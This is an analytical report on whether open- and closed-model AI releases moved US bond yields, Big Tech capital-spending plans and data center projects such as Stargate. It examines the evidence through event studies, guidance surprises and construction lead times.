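A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures. Yields rise when bond prices fall. Economists' models predict that yields will rise if investors become more confident about growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. The models also predict higher yields if investors fear that AI will cause human extinction, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

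The evidence from closed models points the opposite way. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

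To check whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall remained significant with windows of 15 trading days before and after each release (p = 0.039, meaning random dates would produce a result this large about 4% of the time), but not with windows of 30 days (p = 0.132). They found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or Nvidia.

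*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extends an earlier version of the work to 47 releases, 23 of them open. The open group includes Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and releases from Alibaba, Mistral and Google. Over windows of 15 trading days on either side, the median long-term yield fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones. Pooled across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

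The pooled result helps with a puzzle in the original research. By Björkegren's calculation, the earlier estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, a large effect for a handful of product launches when yields averaged only about 4.25%. The total is much smaller if open releases push yields back up.

The 47 windows overlap heavily. Each covers 31 trading days in a period of roughly 700, so an average day falls into about two windows. Björkegren therefore also used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release, and assumes the effects of different releases add together. The table shows his estimates for the 30-year bond, in basis points since the start of the window.

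| | Open releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | +5.7 (p = 0.31) | −13.4 (p < 0.01) | 19.0 (p = 0.01) |
| 15 trading days later | +12.8 (p = 0.06) | −17.6 (p = 0.01) | 30.4 (p < 0.01) |

The fall in yields around closed releases and the gap between the two groups are fairly solid. The rise around open releases is weaker. It becomes hard to distinguish from the general trend when Björkegren uses only data from 2023 and 2024, shortens the window to five days on each side, or controls for other economic news. When he measures the median instead of the mean, most of the rise falls within the range that random dates would produce 90% of the time. The evidence that yields move differently after open and closed releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that open releases raise yields.

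Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek to their four labs. This doesn't contradict Björkegren, who added many more open releases, but it shows that the average depends on which models a researcher counts as important.

Björkegren looked for other differences that could explain the split. He divided the releases by their quality, by their distance from the frontier and by how they changed forecasts of general AI, and he compared Chinese with non-Chinese open models. None of these divisions explained yields as well as whether the weights were open. He offers several possible reasons:

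- Established technology companies can pay for AI from their own cash, while open models allow many other firms to train their own versions or build private computing clusters. If those firms borrow to do so, interest rates rise.
- Investors may think open models will spread the benefits of AI more widely, or lead to more growth.
- They may also think open models carry a greater risk of catastrophe, which would raise yields for the reason given above.
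- Release dates may coincide with other news that affects open and closed models differently.

The borrowing explanation bears most directly on AI spending, but the evidence for it is thin. More borrowing should raise the yields on inflation-protected bonds, which exclude expected inflation. The 30-year yield on these bonds rose by only 7 to 9 basis points around open releases, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.19, and expected inflation rose too. The explanation also mainly concerns borrowing by companies that adopt AI, and their investment could grow a great deal without any frontier lab trying to overtake another.

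Explanations for the fall in yields after closed releases do not easily account for the reaction to open ones. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI should lower government bond yields, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. But open models could also raise productivity, so by this argument their release should lower yields too. Björkegren suggests that bond investors could be reacting to a "race" between open and closed systems, but he means the relative progress of the two technologies, not whether developers are hurrying.

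### The recovery, and what prices can show

The January 2025 panic was brief. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reported that American chip shares rose again the next day, and Confino's *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (2025) found people on Wall Street already calling the reaction overdone. The Next Web later argued against panicking over K3, noting that the market had recovered as capital spending continued.

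The recovery and Nvidia's later sales show that chip demand did not collapse after R1. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected a collapse were wrong about the next eighteen months. They may still have been right that R1 reduced the number of chips needed for a given task. Demand could have grown for other reasons and more than offset that reduction, and Taboga's figures do show an enormous rise in AI use. The recovery also does not show that R1 increased demand, because we don't know how many chips Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

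Prices are good evidence of what investors believed about profits and chip demand. In January 2025, investors briefly believed the premise of the calming hypothesis, that cheap open models would make huge data centers less worthwhile. But prices are very weak evidence of how developers behave. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer wants to beat a rival or serve a customer, so racing and ordinary demand would both have lifted its shares. Developers' own shares are just as hard to interpret. When Alphabet and Meta fell after K3, investors may have expected them to charge less for AI, or to waste money trying to stay ahead.

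Executives decide how many data centers to build, and they had better information than investors about their own customers and research. If they thought the market was wrong about R1, they had little reason to cut their plans.

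## What the large technology companies planned to spend before and after each release

The sell-off of January 2025 came days before the largest chip buyers reported their results. By 6 February, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had all told investors roughly what they would spend that year, and none had cut its plans. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) put their combined capex at $246 billion in 2024, up from $151 billion in 2023, and their plans for 2025 at over $320 billion. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, close to the $406 billion consensus that Aigazine reported as the year's last results came in. By October 2026, their guidance for 2026 totalled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

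### What the totals cover

The table gives the series in billions of dollars.

| | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 (Feb 2025) | Plan for 2026 (early 2026) | Plan for 2026 (July) | Plan for 2026 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77 or 83 | about 105 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Microsoft | about 76 | 80 (year to June 2025) | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
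| All four, including Meta | 246 | 320–325 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

These totals combine figures that the companies calculate differently. The biggest difference is in finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft (2025) reported capex for the last quarter of 2024 of $22.6 billion including finance leases and $15.8 billion in cash excluding them. Amazon counts cash spending plus equipment leases, according to MarketBeat's (2025) transcript of its February 2025 call, but its $220 billion for 2026 is cash only. The data company FactSet's estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026 includes both finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

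The Irish Times put Amazon's 2024 capital spending at $77 billion, while Newsio's *Amazon plans to spend $100 billion this year* (2025) put it at roughly $83 billion. The lower figure probably subtracts what Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives. News reports described the same 2025 plan as an increase of 27% from the higher figure or about 35% from the lower one. Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses, robots and satellites.

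To Vima pointed out that the $320 billion planned for 2025 is based on each company's own fiscal year, and Microsoft's runs from July to June. Half of Microsoft's $80 billion therefore belonged to 2024. At the rate of its latest quarter, Microsoft would have spent about $90 billion in calendar 2025, which would bring the group's plans to around $330 billion.

### Growth and surprise

State Street Global Advisors looked for signs of reduced spending since DeepSeek's breakthrough and pointed to the rise from $246 billion to over $320 billion. That rise doesn't show whether R1 reduced spending, because analysts had forecast a large increase before its release. Suppose a company spent $80 billion last year and was expected to spend $120 billion this year. If a rival's release persuades it to plan only $110 billion, the release has cut its planned spending by $10 billion, even though its spending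 still grows by $30 billion.

A better measure is the surprise, meaning the new guidance minus the forecast that analysts made just before the release. Barchart reported one such revision. After DeepSeek's announcement, the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of the four companies' growth in 2025 from 28% to 32%, for a total of $317 billion:

- Spending in 2024: $317 billion ÷ 1.32 ≈ $240 billion
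- Earlier forecast for 2025: $240 billion × 1.28 ≈ $307 billion
- Growth: $317 billion − $240 billion ≈ $77 billion
- Surprise: $317 billion − $307 billion ≈ $10 billion

On these numbers, about seven eighths of the growth was already in the forecast. But Barchart published them before Alphabet and Amazon had reported, and those two accounted for much of the unexpected growth. A later Morgan Stanley note, covered in *Why Morgan Stanley says the bull case for AI/cloud capex stocks* (2025), put cloud capex for 2025 at $353 billion, also a 32% rise but from a larger base. The new figure was 11 percentage points, or $38 billion, higher than the bank's estimate ten days earlier. Robeco's *Cloud’s silicon lining* gives the revision as nearly $28 billion, perhaps because it starts from a different earlier estimate. The total increase over 2024 was about $86 billion, so between a third and a little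 under half of it was unexpected.

The estimate used as the starting point for this calculation dates from 28 January, ten days before the note and one day after the sell-off, so worries about R1 may already have affected it. Data Center Dynamics reported Morgan Stanley forecasts from late 2024, before R1, which also allow a comparison company by company. Microsoft gave no figure for the calendar year, so the table multiplies its latest quarter by four. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

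| | Forecast, late 2024 | Plan, early February 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.4 | about 105 | +9% |
| Microsoft | 89.9 | about 90 | about 0% |
| Alphabet | 62.6 | 75 | +20% |
| Meta | 52.3 | 60–65 | +15% to +24% |
| **Total** | **301** | **330–335** | **+10% to +11%** |

The total surprise of $29–34 billion is close to the figures in the later reports, but other forecasts give a larger surprise. Deccan Herald reported that analysts polled by LSEG, a data company, had expected Alphabet to spend about $58 billion, which would make Alphabet's surprise $17 billion. The investment firm Deepwater found that investors' average growth forecast for the four companies rose from 23% after the autumn results to 40% after the winter ones (*Investors Still Doubt That the AI Hardware Trade Is Alive and Well*).

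All of these comparisons are evidence against the idea that R1 made the companies cut their plans. They are stronger evidence than the growth figures, because plans rose even relative to expectations. They are much weaker evidence that R1 made the companies spend more. Alphabet had already told investors in October 2024 that its capex would rise in 2025, as its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, reminded them on Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025). Newsio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said the same in October. MarketBeat (2025) reports that Meta announced its plan a few days before the sell-off and then repeated it.

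The two companies with the largest spending surprises, Alphabet and Meta, were the two that relied mainly on their own frontier models. Microsoft, which depended on OpenAI's models, had no surprise. Racing would produce this pattern, since a company with its own model has more to lose from a new rival than one that rents out computers. But four companies is a very small sample, and both Alphabet and Meta had decided to increase spending before investors panicked.

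### How often analysts guess too low

A positive surprise is not good evidence of a reaction to R1, because surprises are not usually close to zero. In August 2025, for example, analysts expected the four companies to increase their capex by a total of $50 billion in 2026, according to the company figures in Morningstar. The companies' guidance in early 2026 implied an increase of about $230 billion.

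The results season of early 2026 is a useful comparison because no open release in the weeks before it had alarmed investors nearly as much as R1 had. When the season began, the consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending was about $540 billion, according to Aigazine. Within weeks the companies had forecast about $650 billion, Bloomberg Government reported in *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*, noted that Amazon's $200 billion forecast was well above Wall Street's estimates.

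| | After R1 (early 2025) | A year later (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the results | $315 billion | $540 billion |
| Forecast or guidance after them | $353 billion | $650 billion |
| Surprise | $38 billion | $110 billion |
| Surprise as a share of the year's growth | 44% | 45% |

The columns cover slightly different groups of companies, so the near-identical shares are partly luck. Still, the surprise after R1 looks ordinary for a period in which analysts kept underestimating these companies' spending. The four also spent about $85 billion more in 2025 than they had planned that February, which is more than twice the surprise in the weeks after R1. By then, they had months of new orders, models and chip prices to respond to.

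### Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, the same day as Alphabet's quarterly call. On that call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", as Barchart later reported. His remark is very unlikely to have been a considered response to a model released that day. Alphabet and Amazon first warned of higher 2025 spending on their calls three months later. By then they had had time to react both to Llama and to three months of customer orders.

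Analysts also underestimated spending in this period. In late 2024, Data Center Dynamics cited an estimate that the four companies would spend over $200 billion that year, up by as much as 50%, but the actual increase was 63%. The surprise for Llama 3.1 cannot be isolated without a forecast from just before that release to compare with guidance from just after it.

The timing was better for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Later that month, Amazon raised its plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The four companies' total guidance, using the midpoint of each range, was about $90 billion higher in July than in January. Some of that rise may date from April, when the companies also reported results, and only Amazon's $20 billion increase clearly came in the weeks after K3.

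By October, when the companies had known about K3 for a full quarter, total planned spending had barely changed. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft lowered its figure by the same amount. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the cut on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cut is therefore weak evidence of whether K3 made Microsoft more cautious.

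Companies also have less freedom to change their spending than their quarterly guidance suggests. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and another $152 billion in obligations that were mostly leases it had signed but not yet begun. The purchase commitments are more than four times its capex for the year, though they include energy and inventory as well as data centers. Even if Alphabet's managers had concluded from K3 that they were building too much, they could not have cancelled most of these commitments by October.

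### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Amazon, Alphabet and other large spenders have told investors to expect spending to rise again in 2027, without giving figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce for nine companies: the four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The Chinese news site 环球网 collects forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Capital Economics and the London research firm Entext in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026).

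| Forecaster | Coverage | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The four companies | About $1 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion, up 50% | |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | Up about 25% | |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | $1.4 trillion, nearly double | Quarterly growth slows sharply or stops by early 2028 |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion, up 60% | |
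| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | Down about 10% |

In October 2026, TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. On a base of $957 billion, that adds about $96 billion. TrendForce linked the higher outlook to more expensive servers, shortages of parts such as memory, and suppliers asking for payment in advance, rather than to K3. When prices rise, a company can spend more than forecast without getting more computing power than it had planned.

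The forecasts for 2028 are useful for judging future releases. JPMorgan has already predicted that spending will level off, so if that happens after an important open model comes out in late 2027, it would not by itself show that the model calmed the race.

### What executives said about open models

On the calls after R1, the executives praised DeepSeek and argued that cheaper AI would increase demand, an effect often called the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that when the price of running models falls, people use them more and developers write more applications. He called this "all good news" for a company like Microsoft. Jassy said Amazon had never seen total spending on a technology fall because the technology became cheaper, though people often assume it will. Pichai said that falling costs would make more uses practical, and that Google's small Flash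 models were among the most efficient available, even compared with DeepSeek's.

The companies mostly attributed their spending to customer demand, and none said that a rival had forced it to spend more. Jassy said Amazon doesn't buy equipment without significant signs of demand, and Ashkenazi said Alphabet had ended 2024 with more demand than it could serve. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had done little to change the companies' outlook.

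The spending figures in these statements deserve more trust than the reasons companies gave for them. A company that gives investors false figures risks lawsuits, and anyone can check the figures a year later. Outsiders cannot check whether a manager approved a data center because of customer orders or fear of a competitor. Executives who had just watched investors sell chip shares also had a reason to say that cheap models would not make their data centers worthless.

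Some of the companies' actions support what they said. Microsoft put R1 on its cloud platform on the day of its earnings call, and Amazon had also moved quickly to offer it. For companies that rent out computing, a good free model is partly a new product to host, so they could gain from it. Their cloud businesses also kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, Amazon's cloud business grew 39% and Google's more than doubled.

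The executives' predictions about capacity were less reliable. Microsoft expected to have roughly enough capacity for near-term demand by June 2025, and Jassy thought Amazon's shortages would start to ease in the second half of that year. But Hood was still describing a shortage in October 2026. Demand grew much faster than they had foreseen, or building took longer than planned, or probably both.

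Demand and racing are also hard to separate as explanations, because some of the hyperscalers' largest customers are frontier labs. Microsoft's new commercial contracts rose 67% in the last quarter of 2024, and Hood said commitments from OpenAI had driven the increase. If OpenAI ordered that computing to stay ahead of DeepSeek or Google, its racing would appear in Microsoft's accounts as customer demand. Nadella and Hood could then be telling the truth about why Microsoft was building even if the spending resulted from a race.

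### Chinese companies as a contrast

In February 2025, about a month after R1's release, the Chinese company Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI computing over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. The pledge is consistent with racing, since a Chinese rival had just released a capable model. But R1 also gave Chinese cloud companies a popular model to host, which could have been a separate reason to invest. Alibaba's figure was also only a commitment.

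Chinese companies plan to spend much less than American ones. Subtracting the four American companies' guidance from TrendForce's total for 2026 leaves roughly $227 billion for Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together, though the definitions behind the two figures differ. Even including Oracle, this is less than a third of what the four plan to spend. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their spending partly reflects what Nvidia is allowed to sell them.

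By November 2026, American and Chinese companies were signaling different spending plans. Amazon and Alphabet promised to spend more in 2027, while Alibaba said it might lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide. 环球网 reports that Tencent had begun to consider how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028. K3 became available to all of these companies at the same time, so it alone can't explain the difference. Any cut by Alibaba may have more to do with its finances or chip supply than with any model.

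A researcher estimating how open releases affected spending would want a comparison group of companies that faced the same AI demand growth, chip prices and interest rates as the hyperscalers but had no reason to care about R1. The researcher would then subtract the change in these companies' plans from the change in the hyperscalers' plans. The two groups' spending would also need to have been moving in parallel before the release.

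There is no group of companies that resembled the large technology companies but was unaffected by R1. Most large American companies outside technology had little reason to react to R1, but their spending was already on a different path. Capital spending rose 40% in 2024 at the seven largest technology companies and 3.5% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to Société Générale figures cited by the Irish Times. Chinese companies were, if anything, more exposed to R1 than American ones. Oracle rents out computing and does not depend on a frontier model of its own, but it was one of Stargate's main investors and so was building for OpenAI.

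## Stargate and the lead times of data centers

Most of the chips that the largest technology companies bought in 2025 probably went into buildings they had started before R1 existed, because a large data center usually takes more than a year to build. This delay limits how much and how soon an open release can change spending. Researchers can use permits and satellite images to check this delay at Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture.

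### From empty land to working chips

Builders measure a data center by the electricity it can use. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Roughly three quarters of a site's power reaches the computers, and builders call this share IT power. The rest goes to cooling and other needs.

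Power is often the slowest part of a data center to arrange. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Lead times for the combined-cycle turbines that large gas plants use also reached seven years. Some developers therefore generate power on site with smaller turbines or engines.

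The building and its contents can take less time. At Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, land clearing began around 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle, which owns the chips there, began delivering them in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September, 16 months after clearing began. Between finishing the roof and switching on the building, workers have to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this unless it has evidence of a longer delay.

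Data center lead times vary a great deal. Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to set up its Colossus data center, according to BOND, but it started with an existing factory. The sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

A company can back out of a data center most cheaply before it signs a lease, by letting a preliminary agreement expire. It can also drop later phases of a campus after the first buildings are up. In March 2026, TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that the two companies had scrapped a plan to expand their Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, perhaps because OpenAI wanted sites suited to newer chips. Microsoft then made a deal for the land next door, so a different tenant took up the expansion.

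Plans for the next few months hardly change. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reviews individual sites, forecasts how much capacity the hyperscalers will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. That forecast changed by only about 1% over six months.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. About two thirds of the cost is therefore for equipment that arrives near the end of the project. A company that lost confidence after R1 could have saved a lot in 2025 by ordering fewer chips, if its contracts allowed it, but a more eager company could not have spent much more, because extra chips need a building with power. The rise in spending in 2025 is therefore fairly good evidence that R1 did not reduce spending, but poor evidence that R1 increased it.

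### A decision made in February 2025

The table shows the earliest quarter in which each kind of change could have appeared if a company changed its plans in February 2025 because of R1.

| Decision | Lease | Building work | Chips delivered | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a lease before signing | Q1 2025 | | | |
| Change the chip order for a building whose roof is just finished | | | Q2–Q3 2025 | Q3 2025 |
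| Start a building where the company already has land and power | | Q1 2025 | Q1–Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| Find a new site and build there | Q3 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3–Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's 150 days. The third assumes that work starts in March 2025 and moves at the pace of Abilene's first building, which received chips after 12 to 13 months and was fully running after 16. The last row adds six months for finding a site, the time OpenAI took to get from starting its search in January 2025 to a large agreement with Oracle in July.

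These dates are optimistic. Abilene's first two buildings were the fastest build Cleanview had measured, and Crusoe, the developer, could not repeat that pace. Permits for the third and fourth buildings gave a completion date of March 2026, but those buildings were still not online that June.

If R1 led companies to start new data centers, most of the resulting chip purchases would have come in 2026 or later. The guidance they gave in February 2025 could reflect a reaction to R1, but mainly through chip orders for buildings already under construction.

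### Stargate before R1

The Stargate plan is older than R1 and Llama 3.1. In March 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer as part of a five-phase program, according to *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*. Land clearing at Abilene began about two months later. In August 2024, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant there, and Texas approved it within six days. Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings in September and ordered ten gas turbines in December.

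OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had been negotiating Stargate for months before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. They launched it with him at the White House on 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release. The launch therefore cannot have been a response to R1, or to DeepSeek-V3, which was released in late December. At most, R1 might have changed what the partners said that day.

Stargate could still be the result of racing against other companies. Cleanview puts the usual cost of an empty data center building with power at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's cost $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. OpenAI and its partners accepted this expense because they thought connecting to the grid would take too long. Paying extra for speed is better evidence of racing than a large total budget, although a company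 with more customers than it can serve has the same reason to pay. Whichever the motive, Crusoe had applied to build the gas plant five months before R1.

Despite the extra expense, OpenAI did not come first. Amazon's grid-powered data center for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview estimates that it then had five times Abilene's capacity.

### The $500 billion pledge and what followed

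Stargate's partners promised to invest $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI and SoftBank reportedly committed $19 billion each, and Oracle and the investment firm MGX $7 billion each, for a total of $52 billion, about a tenth of the $500 billion. In August 2025, journalists reported that the venture had not started work and had raised none of the money for its $500 billion budget. They attributed this to uncertain markets, American trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware.

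OpenAI first tried to arrange its own sites. Its employees traveled the country looking for places that could supply 800 MW to 1.2 GW in 2026 and 2027, according to Longport's *A year after the White House press conference*. But lenders would have charged OpenAI much more than a tenant with better credit, so it was cheaper for Oracle to sign a lease and rent the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI's Stargate team did not meet Oracle about this until the spring. In February 2026, The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* relayed a report that disagreements among the partners had stalled the venture for more than a year.

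OpenAI also made separate deals under the Stargate name. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 GW, at a cost of more than $300 billion over five years. That September OpenAI (2025) announced five new sites, chosen from over 300 proposals, and predicted it would secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. According to Particle.news' *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, it had reached only about 7.5 GW by then and bought last-minute capacity from Amazon and Google to fill the gap.

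OpenAI passed 10 GW in April 2026, later than it forecast in September but well ahead of the original 2029 target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that this figure counted signed contracts and that Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The name also covers a project in the United Arab Emirates. The table compares the announcements with Epoch AI's estimates of the IT power running at Abilene.

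| Date | Planned or contracted | Running at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 GW and $500 billion by 2029 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion | 103 MW |
| April 2026 | Over 10 GW | 206 MW |
| September 2026 | About 8 GW more, in Ohio | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | | 824 MW |

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, or about 6% of the $500 billion. The total spent on Stargate is higher, since work has begun at other sites. But the Texas campuses in Shackelford County and Milam County had no computing power online when Epoch AI checked in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that both will be complete in late 2028, along with the campuses in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan.

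The Ohio project will take longer still. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032. It signed a 20-year lease but will pay only as each part becomes available. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the owner's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site (Deutscher, 2026). The eight gigawatts under lease in 2026 therefore don't show how much has been spent.

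### Whether R1 could have caused the later expansion

OpenAI describes its January 2025 pledge as a commitment to 10 GW as well as $500 billion, so the contracts it signed through April 2026 mostly counted toward a total it had chosen before R1 could have influenced the decision. The Oracle agreement and the five new sites came six to eight months after R1, which was long enough for OpenAI to have changed its plans, but evidence of a reaction to R1 would have to be a bigger target or a faster schedule.

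OpenAI did speed up its schedule in September 2025, when it predicted that it would secure in one year what it had planned to secure in four. It has since gone well beyond 10 GW. OpenAI attributed its growth to customer demand in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In its Ohio announcement, it gave a second reason, to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory".

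That is a competitive motive in the company's own words, but nothing connects it to open models. The rival in OpenAI's internal discussions seems to have been Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Cleanview quotes a 2026 memo in which the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser told employees that securing computing power early had given the company a "real structural advantage" over Anthropic. Kimi K3 is not a plausible cause of the Ohio lease either. OpenAI announced the lease a month after K3, and a deal involving federal land, new power plants and a guarantee from Nvidia would almost certainly have taken longer to negotiate.

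### Microsoft's abandoned leases

The best evidence that R1 made a large company more cautious came from analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen. On 21 February 2025, a month after R1, they wrote that Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" in the United States. Their supplier inquiries also suggested that Microsoft had let agreements lapse for bigger sites totaling over a gigawatt, and had stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025), in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*, reported that the analysts initially guessed that Microsoft might have too much capacity, but that the analysts stressed this was only their interpretation.

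Three days later the same analysts gave a different explanation, that OpenAI was moving some of its work to Oracle and other partners, so Microsoft needed less space and others needed more. They judged the overall effect on demand for rented data centers neutral. Microsoft had agreed in January to let OpenAI use other cloud providers, which supports this explanation.

In March, TD Cowen raised its estimate of Microsoft's pullback to 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reports that the analysts again mentioned oversupply relative to Microsoft's demand forecast, but said the main cause was the company's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Google took over some of the capacity abroad, and Meta took over some in the United States. Data Center Dynamics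 noted that the 2 GW also included projects Microsoft had only postponed.

Microsoft answered that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing strongly in all regions. It said it was still on track to spend $80 billion that fiscal year. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* concluded that the February cancellations affected less than 2% of the roughly 20 GW that Microsoft leased in total. The 2 GW reported in March would be about 10% of that total.

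R1 is a weak explanation for the cuts. The six months covered by the March estimate began in September 2024, so Microsoft probably dropped some of these projects before R1 came out. Google and Meta, which are also frontier developers, had seen R1 when they took over the space, and they would have had little reason to take it if R1 had convinced the industry that it needed fewer data centers. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI switched data center providers, which Stargate would have caused with or without R1.

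### Why event studies work poorly for capital spending

An event study of share prices can use 120 trading days to estimate how a share normally behaves. Companies report capital spending once a quarter, so collecting 120 observations would take 30 years. Pooling the four largest spenders doesn't help much, because they buy similar chips and respond to the same customers and interest rates.

The date of the event is also less useful for studying capital spending than for studying share prices. Investors can sell a share within minutes of learning something, but one decision may affect capital spending for two years. Any window long enough to capture R1's full effect would also include Llama 4, Kimi K3 and dozens of closed releases. Even a one-month window would include the launch of Stargate and the change in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. If companies expected cheap open models before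 R1 arrived, they would have partly adjusted their spending before the window began.

A real effect could easily be too small to detect in such data. Each building at Abilene cost about $3.9 billion. If the four companies had responded to R1 by adding two such buildings in 2025, the extra $7.8 billion would have been only about a quarter of the amount by which their plans that February exceeded earlier forecasts. In an ordinary year, analysts underestimate these companies' spending by far more than $7.8 billion.

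Following individual projects would work better. A researcher could list every site the companies had in progress on 20 January 2025 and sort the sites by stage. A company could change little about a half-finished building, but it could still speed up, enlarge or abandon a project that existed only as a permit application or a preliminary agreement. If R1 intensified racing, these early projects should have reached a signed lease or a construction start faster than similar projects had a year before, while the half-finished buildings kept to their schedules. The half-finished buildings would partly make up for the lack of a comparison group of unaffected companies.

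Records of chip orders would be even more useful, especially if they included requested delivery dates and any premium for early delivery. A company that pays more to get the same chips three months sooner is clearly buying speed, though it may be for its customers. Outsiders rarely see such records. TD Cowen tried to piece together similar information about leases by asking suppliers.

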